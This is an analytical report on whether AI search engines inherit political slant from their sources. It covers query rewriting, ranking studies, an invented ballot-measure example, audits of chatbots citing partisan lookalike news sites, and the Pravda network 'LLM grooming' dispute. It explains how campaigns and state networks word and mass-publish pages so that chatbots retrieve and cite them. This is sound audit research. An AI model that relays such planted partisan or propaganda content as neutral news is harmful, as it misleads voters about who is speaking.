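# Whether AI search engines inherit political slant from their sources, and how to audit their cited answers

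## How an AI search engine produces a cited answer, and where slant can enter

An AI search engine answers a question by searching the web and writing a response with links to pages. Examples include chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and the AI summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Whereas a traditional search engine lists pages for the reader to choose from, an AI search engine selects pages and condenses them into a few paragraphs. The reader may therefore not notice if most of those pages came from one side of a political dispute.

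An answer inherits political slant from its sources if replacing them with other pages would change the slant. Slant can also have causes that have little to do with the sources, and the finished answer may look the same in either case.

### How many people ask these systems about news and elections

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults ask chatbots about the election, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people on 12–18 October. Of those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to a local news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026) puts daily use of chatbots for information about government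 at 11%, up from 6% in 2024.

These figures probably understate exposure, because an ordinary search can also bring up an AI summary. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% said they were likely to use Google Search. The number of political Google searches that produce a summary is unknown.

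The pattern is similar outside the United States. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about links, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So more than half of the chatbot users in those markets do not regularly open the pages behind an answer.

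### From the question to the search queries

In the invented city of Harlow Bay, residents are about to vote on Measure 7, which would cap yearly rent increases at 3%. A resident asks an AI search engine, "What will happen if Measure 7 passes?"

The engine seldom searches for the user's exact words. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for its search providers. Google's AI features use a similar method called "query fan-out". In an interview covered by Search Engine Journal, a Google engineer explained that these features split a complex question into parallel sub-queries, retrieve results for each and combine them into one answer.

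Two research groups measured this step in 2026, but neither used political questions. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to small OpenAI and Google models 13 times through their programming interfaces. The OpenAI model (GPT-5.4 nano) wrote about four keyword-style queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. Its queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 general questions 20 times each and used the data that the ChatGPT website sends to the browser. GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" mode averaged 1.45 queries per answer. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" mode averaged almost 12, over three rounds of searching.

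Slant can enter here through the user. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reviews audits of ordinary search engines, which found that queries differ in political orientation and that the results differ with them. A Harlow Bay resident who asks how Measure 7 will "stop landlords gouging tenants" will probably get different pages from one who asks how it will "worsen the housing shortage". Hsu reported in the New York Times that answers to election questions can also vary by user (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*), although the researchers involved thought it too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias.

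The model can also add slant when it writes its search queries. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT put a brand the user had not mentioned into 28% of its queries. When the model already associated a brand with the question, it included that brand in its searches in 67% of cases, compared with 11% otherwise. If the same happens with politics, a neutral question about rents could lead to a search for a particular party or lobby group. The search language matters too. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about 70% of runs, so the pages it finds may come from another country's press.

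### Retrieval and ranking

Retrieval, the step that finds and ranks the pages the language model will read, sets a hard limit on what the engine can cite. In Chen and Koudas's replay, all 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited had first appeared in its own search results.

A search engine can return a page only if its provider has a copy, which depends partly on whether the site allows the provider's crawler, the program that collects pages. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for search, according to *ChatGPT Search*, a marketing guide, so a publisher can block one and allow the other. Suppose the established newspapers in a region block the search crawler, while campaign sites, which are free to read and meant to reach many readers, allow it. The pool of pages would then be politically slanted before the search engine ranked any of them.

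Ranking narrows the pool of pages further. ChatGPT's ranking depended more on a page's meaning than on its exact wording. Pages whose title and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask were cited more often than other pages on the same site. A campaign could exploit this by wording its pages to match voters' questions. If few newsrooms cover a local ballot measure, a handful of such pages could fill much of the ranked list.

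An ordinary results page doesn't show which sources an AI search engine will use. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half of them came from websites that did appear there. *Navigating the Shift*, an earlier paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, compared the sites engines cited for shopping questions with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4% for GPT-4o and 15% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six US states and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of responses and Google's AI in 55.6%, while Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of all cited links in 2026.

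### What the model does with the pages

The engine passes some of the retrieved text to the language model, often as excerpts. It consults far more pages than it cites. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. For GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidates and 6.5 citations, including supporting pages the user may not see listed.

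A page's position in the search results can substantially affect whether an AI search engine cites it. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. That could mean that better pages rank higher, so Chen and Koudas tested models from OpenAI and Google by showing them eight sources, each in every position. The OpenAI model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's model cited it in 57–59% of answers regardless of position. The order of the pages can therefore introduce slant into the OpenAI model's answers, but it seems not to do so in Google's.

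In another of their experiments, hiding or revealing publishers' names barely changed how the models ranked products, while revealing brand names changed the rankings a good deal. If models treat political text the same way, an article from a campaign, or from a partisan site that passes for a newspaper, may carry about as much weight as a news agency's. The experiment used small models and product descriptions, so it only gives a reason to test this on political pages.

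The model then writes the answer. It selects which claims to take from each page and which to leave out, and either states each claim as fact or attributes it to someone. Opinions and associations from training can shape all of these choices, and can also supply material that no page contains. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, none of the cited pages named that brand.

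Training seems to matter more when the subject is well known. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of retrieved snippets, asked it for a ranking, then swapped two names throughout the snippets and asked again. Rankings of well-known products moved by an average of 2.60 places, while rankings of obscure ones, such as family-law firms in Toronto, moved by 4.63. They conclude that the model relies on its training for familiar subjects and on the retrieved text for obscure ones. The swap is weaker evidence than it appears, because shuffling the order of the snippets moved the same rankings by 2.30 and 4.15 places. Still, if a model learned nothing about Measure 7 in training, the retrieved pages probably matter more there than on abortion or gun control, which the training text covers extensively.

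The last part of a cited answer is its links. A model may produce them along with each sentence, or a later step may match finished sentences to pages that seem to fit. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. A wrong link can change how much a reader trusts an answer, even though it does not slant the wording. For example, a campaign's claim looks more reliable with a link to a news agency beside it.

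### Which of these routes are inheritance

Crawler access and ranking affect an answer only through the pages the engine retrieves. If they skew those pages politically and the answer leans the same way as a result, the answer has inherited slant from its sources. Opinions that the model learned in training and writes directly into the answer are not inherited from sources, because the answer would lean the same way whatever the engine retrieved.

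The user's wording can steer the search towards certain pages, and it can also prompt the model to go along with the user's framing regardless of what those pages say. Training gives the model associations that shape both its search queries and its preference among websites. Chen and Koudas found that 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to sites that the model also named for the same question without searching, compared with 25% when they used the sites it named for a different question.

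Slant is harder to attribute when the model selects among the retrieved pages. Suppose the engine retrieves an even mix and the model uses only the pages that oppose the cap. The model's selection produced the slant, but removing those pages would also change the answer. An audit that reports inherited slant therefore has to state which pages it substituted for the originals.

### Four questions that an audit has to keep apart

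Published findings on political slant in AI search answer one or more of these questions, and readers often take an answer to one as an answer to all:

- Which way do the cited sources lean?
- Which way does the text of the answer lean?
- Does the lean of the sources cause the lean of the text?
- Do the cited pages support the claims that link to them?

Using conversations from March to May 2025, Yang found that the news citations of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models had a pronounced liberal lean. Yang measured the slant of the cited sources, which can differ from the slant of the answers. An engine can write a neutral paragraph using plain facts from a left-leaning newspaper, and it can write a one-sided paragraph from a balanced set of pages.

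Even when an answer leans the same way as the pages it cites, the pages may not be the cause. The resident's question about landlords gouging tenants may lead the search engine both to retrieve pages that favour the cap and to write an answer that favours it. To separate the effect of the pages from that of the question, an auditor has to keep the question fixed and change the pages. A study of a Japanese election addresses this causal question.

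Citation checks usually measure citation recall, the share of an answer's claims that the cited pages fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. An answer can score perfectly on both and still favour one side through what it leaves out.

### The Measure 7 answer

In the invented case, the engine retrieves five pages for the resident's question. The top two come from the *Harlow Bay Ledger*, a lookalike news site that the campaign against Measure 7 runs and presents as an independent local paper.

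| Rank | Page | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Ledger* story on builders | A builders' association expects its members to cancel projects; rental homes fell by 6% in another city after a similar cap; a poll, paid for by the campaign, in which most residents oppose the measure |
| 2 | *Ledger* story on landlords | Owners of small buildings would sell; enforcement would cost the city $4 million a year |
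| 3 | Wire report (from a news agency) | The terms of the measure; the builders' association expects cancelled projects; a tenants' union expects fewer evictions; no polling |
| 4 | Page of a left-of-centre party that backs the measure | A typical renter would save $600 a year |
| 5 | University study of the other city's cap | Rental homes fell by 6%; tenants became more likely to stay in their homes; no data on rents in uncapped buildings |

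The engine writes an answer with ten claims and twelve citations.

| | Claim in the answer | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure 7 would cap yearly rent increases at 3%. | Wire report |
| 2 | Buildings less than 15 years old would be exempt, under the terms of the measure. | Wire report |
| 3 | Builders expect to cancel projects if it passes. | *Ledger* on builders; wire report |
| 4 | Owners of small buildings would sell. | *Ledger* on landlords |
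| 5 | Enforcement would cost the city $4 million a year. | *Ledger* on landlords |
| 6 | Rental homes fell by 6% in another city after a similar cap. | University study; *Ledger* on builders |
| 7 | Supporters say a typical renter would save $600 a year. | Party page |
| 8 | Rents in uncapped buildings would rise. | University study |
| 9 | Most residents oppose the measure. | *Ledger* on builders; wire report |
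| 10 | On balance, the city would have fewer homes to rent. | None |

The wire report does describe the exemption in claim 2. The answer links to the *Ledger* by name but doesn't mention the campaign that runs it.

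## Partisan websites cited as news in election answers

Two tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 found AI search engines citing lookalike news sites similar to the fictional *Harlow Bay Ledger*. These sites present themselves as independent news outlets, but a party, a campaign or an undisclosed interest runs them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news outlets, tested seven chatbots and published its results in September. NPR, the US public broadcaster, tested ChatGPT and Google's products in October. Both counted how often an answer cited a lookalike site.

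### Who runs lookalike news sites

American political groups ran such sites, which journalists nicknamed "pink slime", well before chatbots could search the web. Metric Media, a network of nearly 1,300 sites, received money from organisations tied to conservative donors such as Richard Uihlein and Peter Thiel, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs*. Democratic operatives set up at least 51 locally branded sites before the 2022 midterms, and candidates then cited them in advertisements as though they were press coverage, according to Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022). Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2022), in *Just in time for the midterms*, described five pro-Democratic sites that mixed political articles with stories about Pennsylvania's lakes and a Michigan museum.

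Allies of both parties ran partisan news sites again in 2026. One Nation, a non-profit that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, runs at least six sites in states with important Senate races, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. One of them, the *Alaska Navigator*, calls itself independent news and names its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site. An unsigned article there credited Senator Dan Sullivan with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence was his vote for a bill that 83 other senators also supported. Another site, the *Peach State Post*, reprinted the full text of a story from an Atlanta news website, so these sites carry some ordinary reporting.

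On the Democratic side, Courier Newsroom was expanding to 20 state outlets before the midterms, according to *Dem ‘Fake News’ Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms* in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. Another Free Beacon article, *Soros-Funded Fake News Site Falsely Identified Abdul El-Sayed as 'Veteran'* (Anderson and Goodman, 2026), described a mailer from the *Michigan Independent*, which belongs to a group founded by the Democratic operative David Brock. The mailer printed a coffee cake recipe alongside a headline that called El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee, a veteran, although he never served in the military.

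These sites differ in how much they disclose. One Nation discloses that it owns the *Navigator*, but readers have to scroll far down the page to find this. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes a right-leaning California site, the *Courier*, that discloses neither its owners nor its funders. An auditor has to decide which of these sites to count, and the audit's result depends partly on that choice.

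### NPR's test and the *Kalamazoo Beacon*

NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, as having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* says it covers Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, and its source code labels its pages as news articles. But NPR found that all 16 of its published stories were about McCann (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026).

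The *Beacon* is one of ten such sites, each promoting a different Democrat in a competitive House race. Each of the ten candidates also has a second site of opinion articles urging people to vote for them. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified all these sites as part of a group of 37. The others promote candidates for federal, state and local office, mostly Democrats, along with some in nonpartisan races such as judgeships. Most of the 37 are openly partisan, so the charge of posing as news applies to only some of them.

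The 37 sites probably have one operator, since they all went up on 15 September and all but one were registered within eight minutes. NPR could not identify the operator. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network promoted, and the party's House campaign committee both denied being behind it. McCann and three Democratic super PACs did not reply. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns will understandably try to tailor their message to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

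On 22 and 23 October NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search, once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers, or about half. Of those, 17 cited a site posing as a local news outlet and two cited the network's state-level sites. Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven times. The sites did not appear on the first page of Google's results or in its AI summaries.

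Google may have done better because it had already acted against this network. In early October, at least one of the sites was on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, an established reference site on elections. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". If that action explains the result, the result shows that Google can remove a network it has noticed, but is weaker evidence of how Google treats lookalike sites in general.

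OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements, and that the company acts on issues reported to it. After this reply, NPR ran one query five times. ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* in all five answers, but said in only some of them that McCann had the most detailed plan.

This small rerun is the best evidence from either test on how a lookalike site relates to the wording of an answer. ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* consistently but its verdict on McCann varied, so the citation alone did not determine the verdict. Citing the *Beacon* may still have made a favourable verdict more likely, but to test that, an auditor would need answers that ChatGPT wrote without access to the site. It is also possible that McCann really had published the most detailed plan.

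### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

NewsGuard's analysts published a broader test in Politico Magazine on 25 September. They used election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers, 24 from each chatbot. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the percentages, and the number of answers can be calculated from them.

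| Chatbot | Answers citing at least one partisan lookalike site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

ChatGPT and Grok are ten answers apart, which is a large gap for a sample this small. The chatbots in the middle differ by only an answer or two, so their order means little. The overall figure is also uncertain, and because NewsGuard chose the questions with these sites in mind, it doesn't measure the share of all election answers that cite such a site.

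The chatbots identified a cited site as partisan in only one of the 168 answers. This lack of disclosure is perhaps more worrying than the rate of partisan citations, because it doesn't depend much on how NewsGuard chose its questions. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text, even if other links followed at the end.

Gemini's clean record in NPR's test covers only one network, which Google had caught breaking its rules. Gemini cited other partisan sites in two-fifths of its answers to NewsGuard. A site with a declared political owner may not break Google's rules.

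Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers (about 61) and right-leaning ones in 11.9% (about 20). These counts add up to the 81 answers in the table, so it seems no answer cited lookalike newspaper sites from both sides.

NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, and this could explain why the chatbots cited left-leaning sites more often. If these networks had three times as many relevant pages, a search engine with no political slant would cite them roughly three times as often. An auditor would have to count the pages available from each side for each question to separate slant from a difference in supply.

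Alaska's Senate race shows that a site's name may not reveal who runs it. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation runs the *Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a local newspaper, reported who was behind the two sites and clarified that it had no connection with the similarly named *Alaska Independent*. If a chatbot cites all three by name alone, readers can't tell which one is the newspaper.

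NewsGuard has a financial interest in these findings. It sells its ratings to advertisers, and in 2023 it announced that it would license them to AI companies, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026). In May, four months before the audit came out, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its $4.95-a-month browser extension would show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard is also launching its own AI answer service, which would compete with the products it tested.

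None of this makes the counts wrong, and anyone can check whether an answer links to the *Alaska Navigator*. NewsGuard's interest matters more for its analysts' own choices, such as which sites to list and which questions to ask. Conservatives also dispute the company's judgement of news outlets. Sibarium, who writes for the Washington Free Beacon, objects that it rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. Politico published the audit but did not repeat it. NPR's test gives some independent support because it found a similar rate for a different set of sites, though only for ChatGPT.

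### Why search engines retrieve these pages

The simplest explanation is that search engines often find little else. Newspapers cover a Senate race in detail, but a city council candidate may be the only person who has written about their views on housing. Researchers use the term "data void" for a question on which few reliable pages exist. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates whom one site in the network, the *Wolverine State Report*, had covered, ChatGPT cited that site every time.

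Questions about how to vote differ from questions about candidates because a state or county publishes the official answer. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes an audit that used mostly questions about how to vote. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, wrote 20 questions for each of ten states, 15 about the time, place and manner of voting and five about disputed claims. It collected 400 answers from each of six models. Results for one type of question shouldn't be applied to the other, because an audit like this could find few lookalike sites even if the same models often cited them in answers about candidates.

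The way partisan sites present themselves probably also helps them get cited. The network that NPR examined labelled its articles as news and was open to AI companies' crawlers. A search engine that uses the label without checking who runs the site could rank the *Beacon* as high as a real local paper. The language model may not correct the mistake if publishers' names have as little effect on how it treats political pages as they had in Chen and Koudas's product rankings.

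ChatGPT also tends to cite pages whose wording closely matches the question. Many articles in the network were written as questions and answers, and the *Beacon* wrote almost entirely about McCann's record and policy positions. A newspaper's report on the same race might not mention affordability until the ninth paragraph, so it would match the voter's question less closely.

Finally, these sites can produce a lot of text with little effort. VisionHeight noted that the network posted articles in large batches in September and October, and suspected that the operator had used AI to write some of them. A newsroom with two reporters cannot publish that much, and each extra page makes it more likely that the site will match a user's question.

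Neither NPR nor NewsGuard tested these explanations separately. NPR's comparison of ChatGPT with Google offers a clue, because the results were very different even though the questions and the sites were the same. Google's spokesperson said that its AI features rely on the ranking systems of ordinary search, which are meant to block spam. If those systems had dropped the network's sites, Gemini's language model could not have cited them, and the difference would lie in retrieval rather than in how the models wrote their answers.

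### From a partisan citation to a slanted answer

An answer can cite a partisan site and still be fair. The *Navigator*'s fentanyl article contains a true statement, that Sullivan voted for the bill, and a campaign message, that Sullivan leads the fight against trafficking. A chatbot that used only the vote would give the reader an accurate fact with a poor source. If it repeated the campaign message, its answer would pick up the site's slant. NewsGuard would count both answers the same way.

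A site could also slant an answer even when every statement on it is true, because its operator chooses what to cover. The *Beacon* had 16 stories about McCann and none about the other candidates. A model that compares the candidates using such pages might judge McCann's plan the most detailed simply because it read more about it.

Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The study's headline failure rate of 90% on election questions is hard to use here because it combines factual errors, bias and poor choice of sources,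 so an answer with a wrong date counts as a failure just as one that favours a candidate does.

Three of the chatbots gave left-leaning answers in Forum AI's study, and the chatbots as a group cited mostly left-leaning sites in NewsGuard's. These results don't show that the sources caused the slant, because the studies used different questions and a model's training can make it lean left whatever it retrieves. An auditor would at least need to know whether the answers that cited a left-leaning site leaned further left than other answers to the same question.

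The effect on voters is even less certain. NewsGuard measured what its test answers cited, not whether anyone believed them or voted differently. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 13% of US adults said they used chatbots to get news, and only some of them will have asked about a race that a lookalike site covered. Most people who get news from chatbots do not regularly click through to the source, so those who did ask probably saw the site's name but never opened it. A reader who did not open the *Kalamazoo Beacon* would not have seen that every story in it was about the same man.

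## State propaganda and conspiracy theories in AI search answers

Foreign governments also publish pages that AI search engines can retrieve, and they publish far more of them than the lookalike news sites in American races do. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in dozens of languages. Chatbots sometimes cite these sites, but researchers disagree about how often and whether the network's mass publishing is the cause.

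### The dispute over the Pravda network

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in a third of their answers. An IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network, according to the French government agency Viginum. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

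Hardly anyone reads these sites. One of the English-language ones had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project inferred that the operators are writing for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". It involves publishing so much text that some ends up in language models' training data or in the results of their web searches. The low readership is consistent with this theory, but it doesn't show that the tactic works.

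NewsGuard tested 15 false claims, including one that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social in Ukraine. It put each claim to each chatbot as an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no link to the network. Some of these came from the two chatbots, out of ten, that never cite sources. In other cases the claim may have come from Russian state media, the chatbot's training data or the wording of the question.

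In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues describe a similar test they ran on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard published its report. They put 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them from NewsGuard's report, to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2), asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. They found little support for the grooming theory and concluded that data voids were the more likely explanation for the links they did find.

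| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims in innocent, leading and malign versions | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The two tests roughly agree on how often chatbots link to the network. They disagree much more about how often chatbots repeat its claims.

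### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap comes from how the questions were worded, since a leading question can steer both the search and the answer. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda.

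For the ISD study *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Sources that he attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Malicious wording therefore roughly doubled the rate compared with neutral wording. ISD counted citations rather than false statements, but a doubling would still explain only part of a sixfold gap.

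The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with just a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The same cautious answer could therefore count as misinformation under NewsGuard's scoring but not under theirs.

NewsGuard may have changed the later result by publicising several of the false claims in its report and explaining why they were wrong. By April, a chatbot that searched for the Truth Social story could find the correction. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) describes trying two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, which both called the claims false and linked to fact-checks. This fits the explanation, though two prompts are only anecdotal evidence.

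### What data voids explain

*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix by Alyukov and colleagues (2025), contains the best evidence for data voids. Three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, drew no Pravda links in 96 answers. All 34 links came from answers to the ten more detailed questions.

Answers to questions about biological weapons suggest that a close match with a Pravda story was not enough to produce a link to Pravda, and that Copilot used the network where it found little else. Pro-Kremlin sites have claimed that the United States develops such weapons in Ukraine, a claim that reputable news organisations have widely debunked. No chatbot linked to Pravda when asked about Ukraine, even when the question closely followed a Pravda story about two dozen secret laboratories. But when the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing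 biological weapons in Armenia, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers.

This is still an inference, because the researchers did not count the reliable pages available for each question. It also depends heavily on Copilot, which gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Grok gave the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

Mass publishing may also help fill data voids, because a network that translates everything pro-Kremlin sources publish will cover niche topics too. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda network translates in this way, whereas a campaign designed to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics. NewsGuard's analysts warn in Lawfare that a handful of unreliable sources can shape an answer on a thinly covered subject.

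Counting links to the Pravda network cannot show whether it has influenced training, because a model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to Pravda. Those errors could have come from training, other websites or guesswork.

The Pravda network's material can also reach chatbots through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that used Pravda pages as references. An auditor who searches only for Pravda web addresses would miss a false claim that reached the chatbot through Wikipedia.

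### NPR's test of chatbots and search engines in 2026

A more recent test suggests that chatbots now handle foreign propaganda fairly well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

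On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

In early 2025, the chatbots NewsGuard tested debunked false claims in only 48% of answers. Chatbots have probably improved since then, but the newer test had no malign prompts and covered fewer chatbots, so comparing the two figures does not show by how much. Progress has not been steady. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests doubled in the year to August 2025, as companies gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to refuse a question.

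NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. For this comparison, an AI answer failed if it never challenged the false narrative, and a page of search results failed if the only relevant links repeated the false narrative. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

A results page could pass with a single accurate link, even one that few users would click, which makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive. However, including Yandex may have made search engines as a group look worse than the ones most people use.

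The summaries also varied widely by search engine. Google's debunked the narratives most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, so repeating those queries will reveal little about how Bing handles new ones.

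Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context. The test indeed cannot measure how often ordinary users encounter false narratives. Whether the context is useful depends on where it appears. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but it actually came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and NPR did not count this as a debunk.

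#### Sources and language

The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search results did. Claude cited such outlets more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. This pattern is consistent with Claude inheriting slant from its sources, but it could also result from data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages on the web. On those topics, Claude will cite more state media and have less evidence that a false story is false. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his unpublished work links inaccurate answers to topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

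NPR asked its questions only in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools with ten pro-China falsehoods in Mandarin and English. The tools repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The NewsGuard researchers attribute this gap to differences in the sources and systems behind the answers. Changing the language also changes which parts of its training a model draws on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retrieved pages.

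A second NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots. Refusals to answer counted as failures and were the main reason for the difference, so the result mostly reflects censorship, which leaves users uninformed, rather than the spread of false claims.

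### State-aligned outlets among the citations

Two studies counted citations of state-aligned outlets, whether or not the answers repeated a falsehood. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of the 300 answers he examined, but only two links to the Pravda network. Nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited a Russian state-attributed source, while answers about Ukrainian refugees cited them least often.

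In one of his examples, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an English-language article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster under EU sanctions. It cited the repost in reply to malicious prompts in Italian, Spanish and German. A filter that blocked only RT's own website would not have caught it.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against US adversaries, reported a much higher figure. According to its *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, its researchers asked roughly 180 questions about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. They used neutral and slanted versions of each question and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources."

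It is unclear whether this percentage counts questions or individual answers. The memo lists 171 questions, so three chatbots would have given 513 answers. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, cannot have appeared in 52% of those answers (about 267), because the memo counts only 228 citations of it. The 52% is probably the share of questions for which at least one chatbot cited Al Jazeera. If FDD calculated its headline figure the same way, fewer than 57% of individual answers cited a state-aligned outlet.

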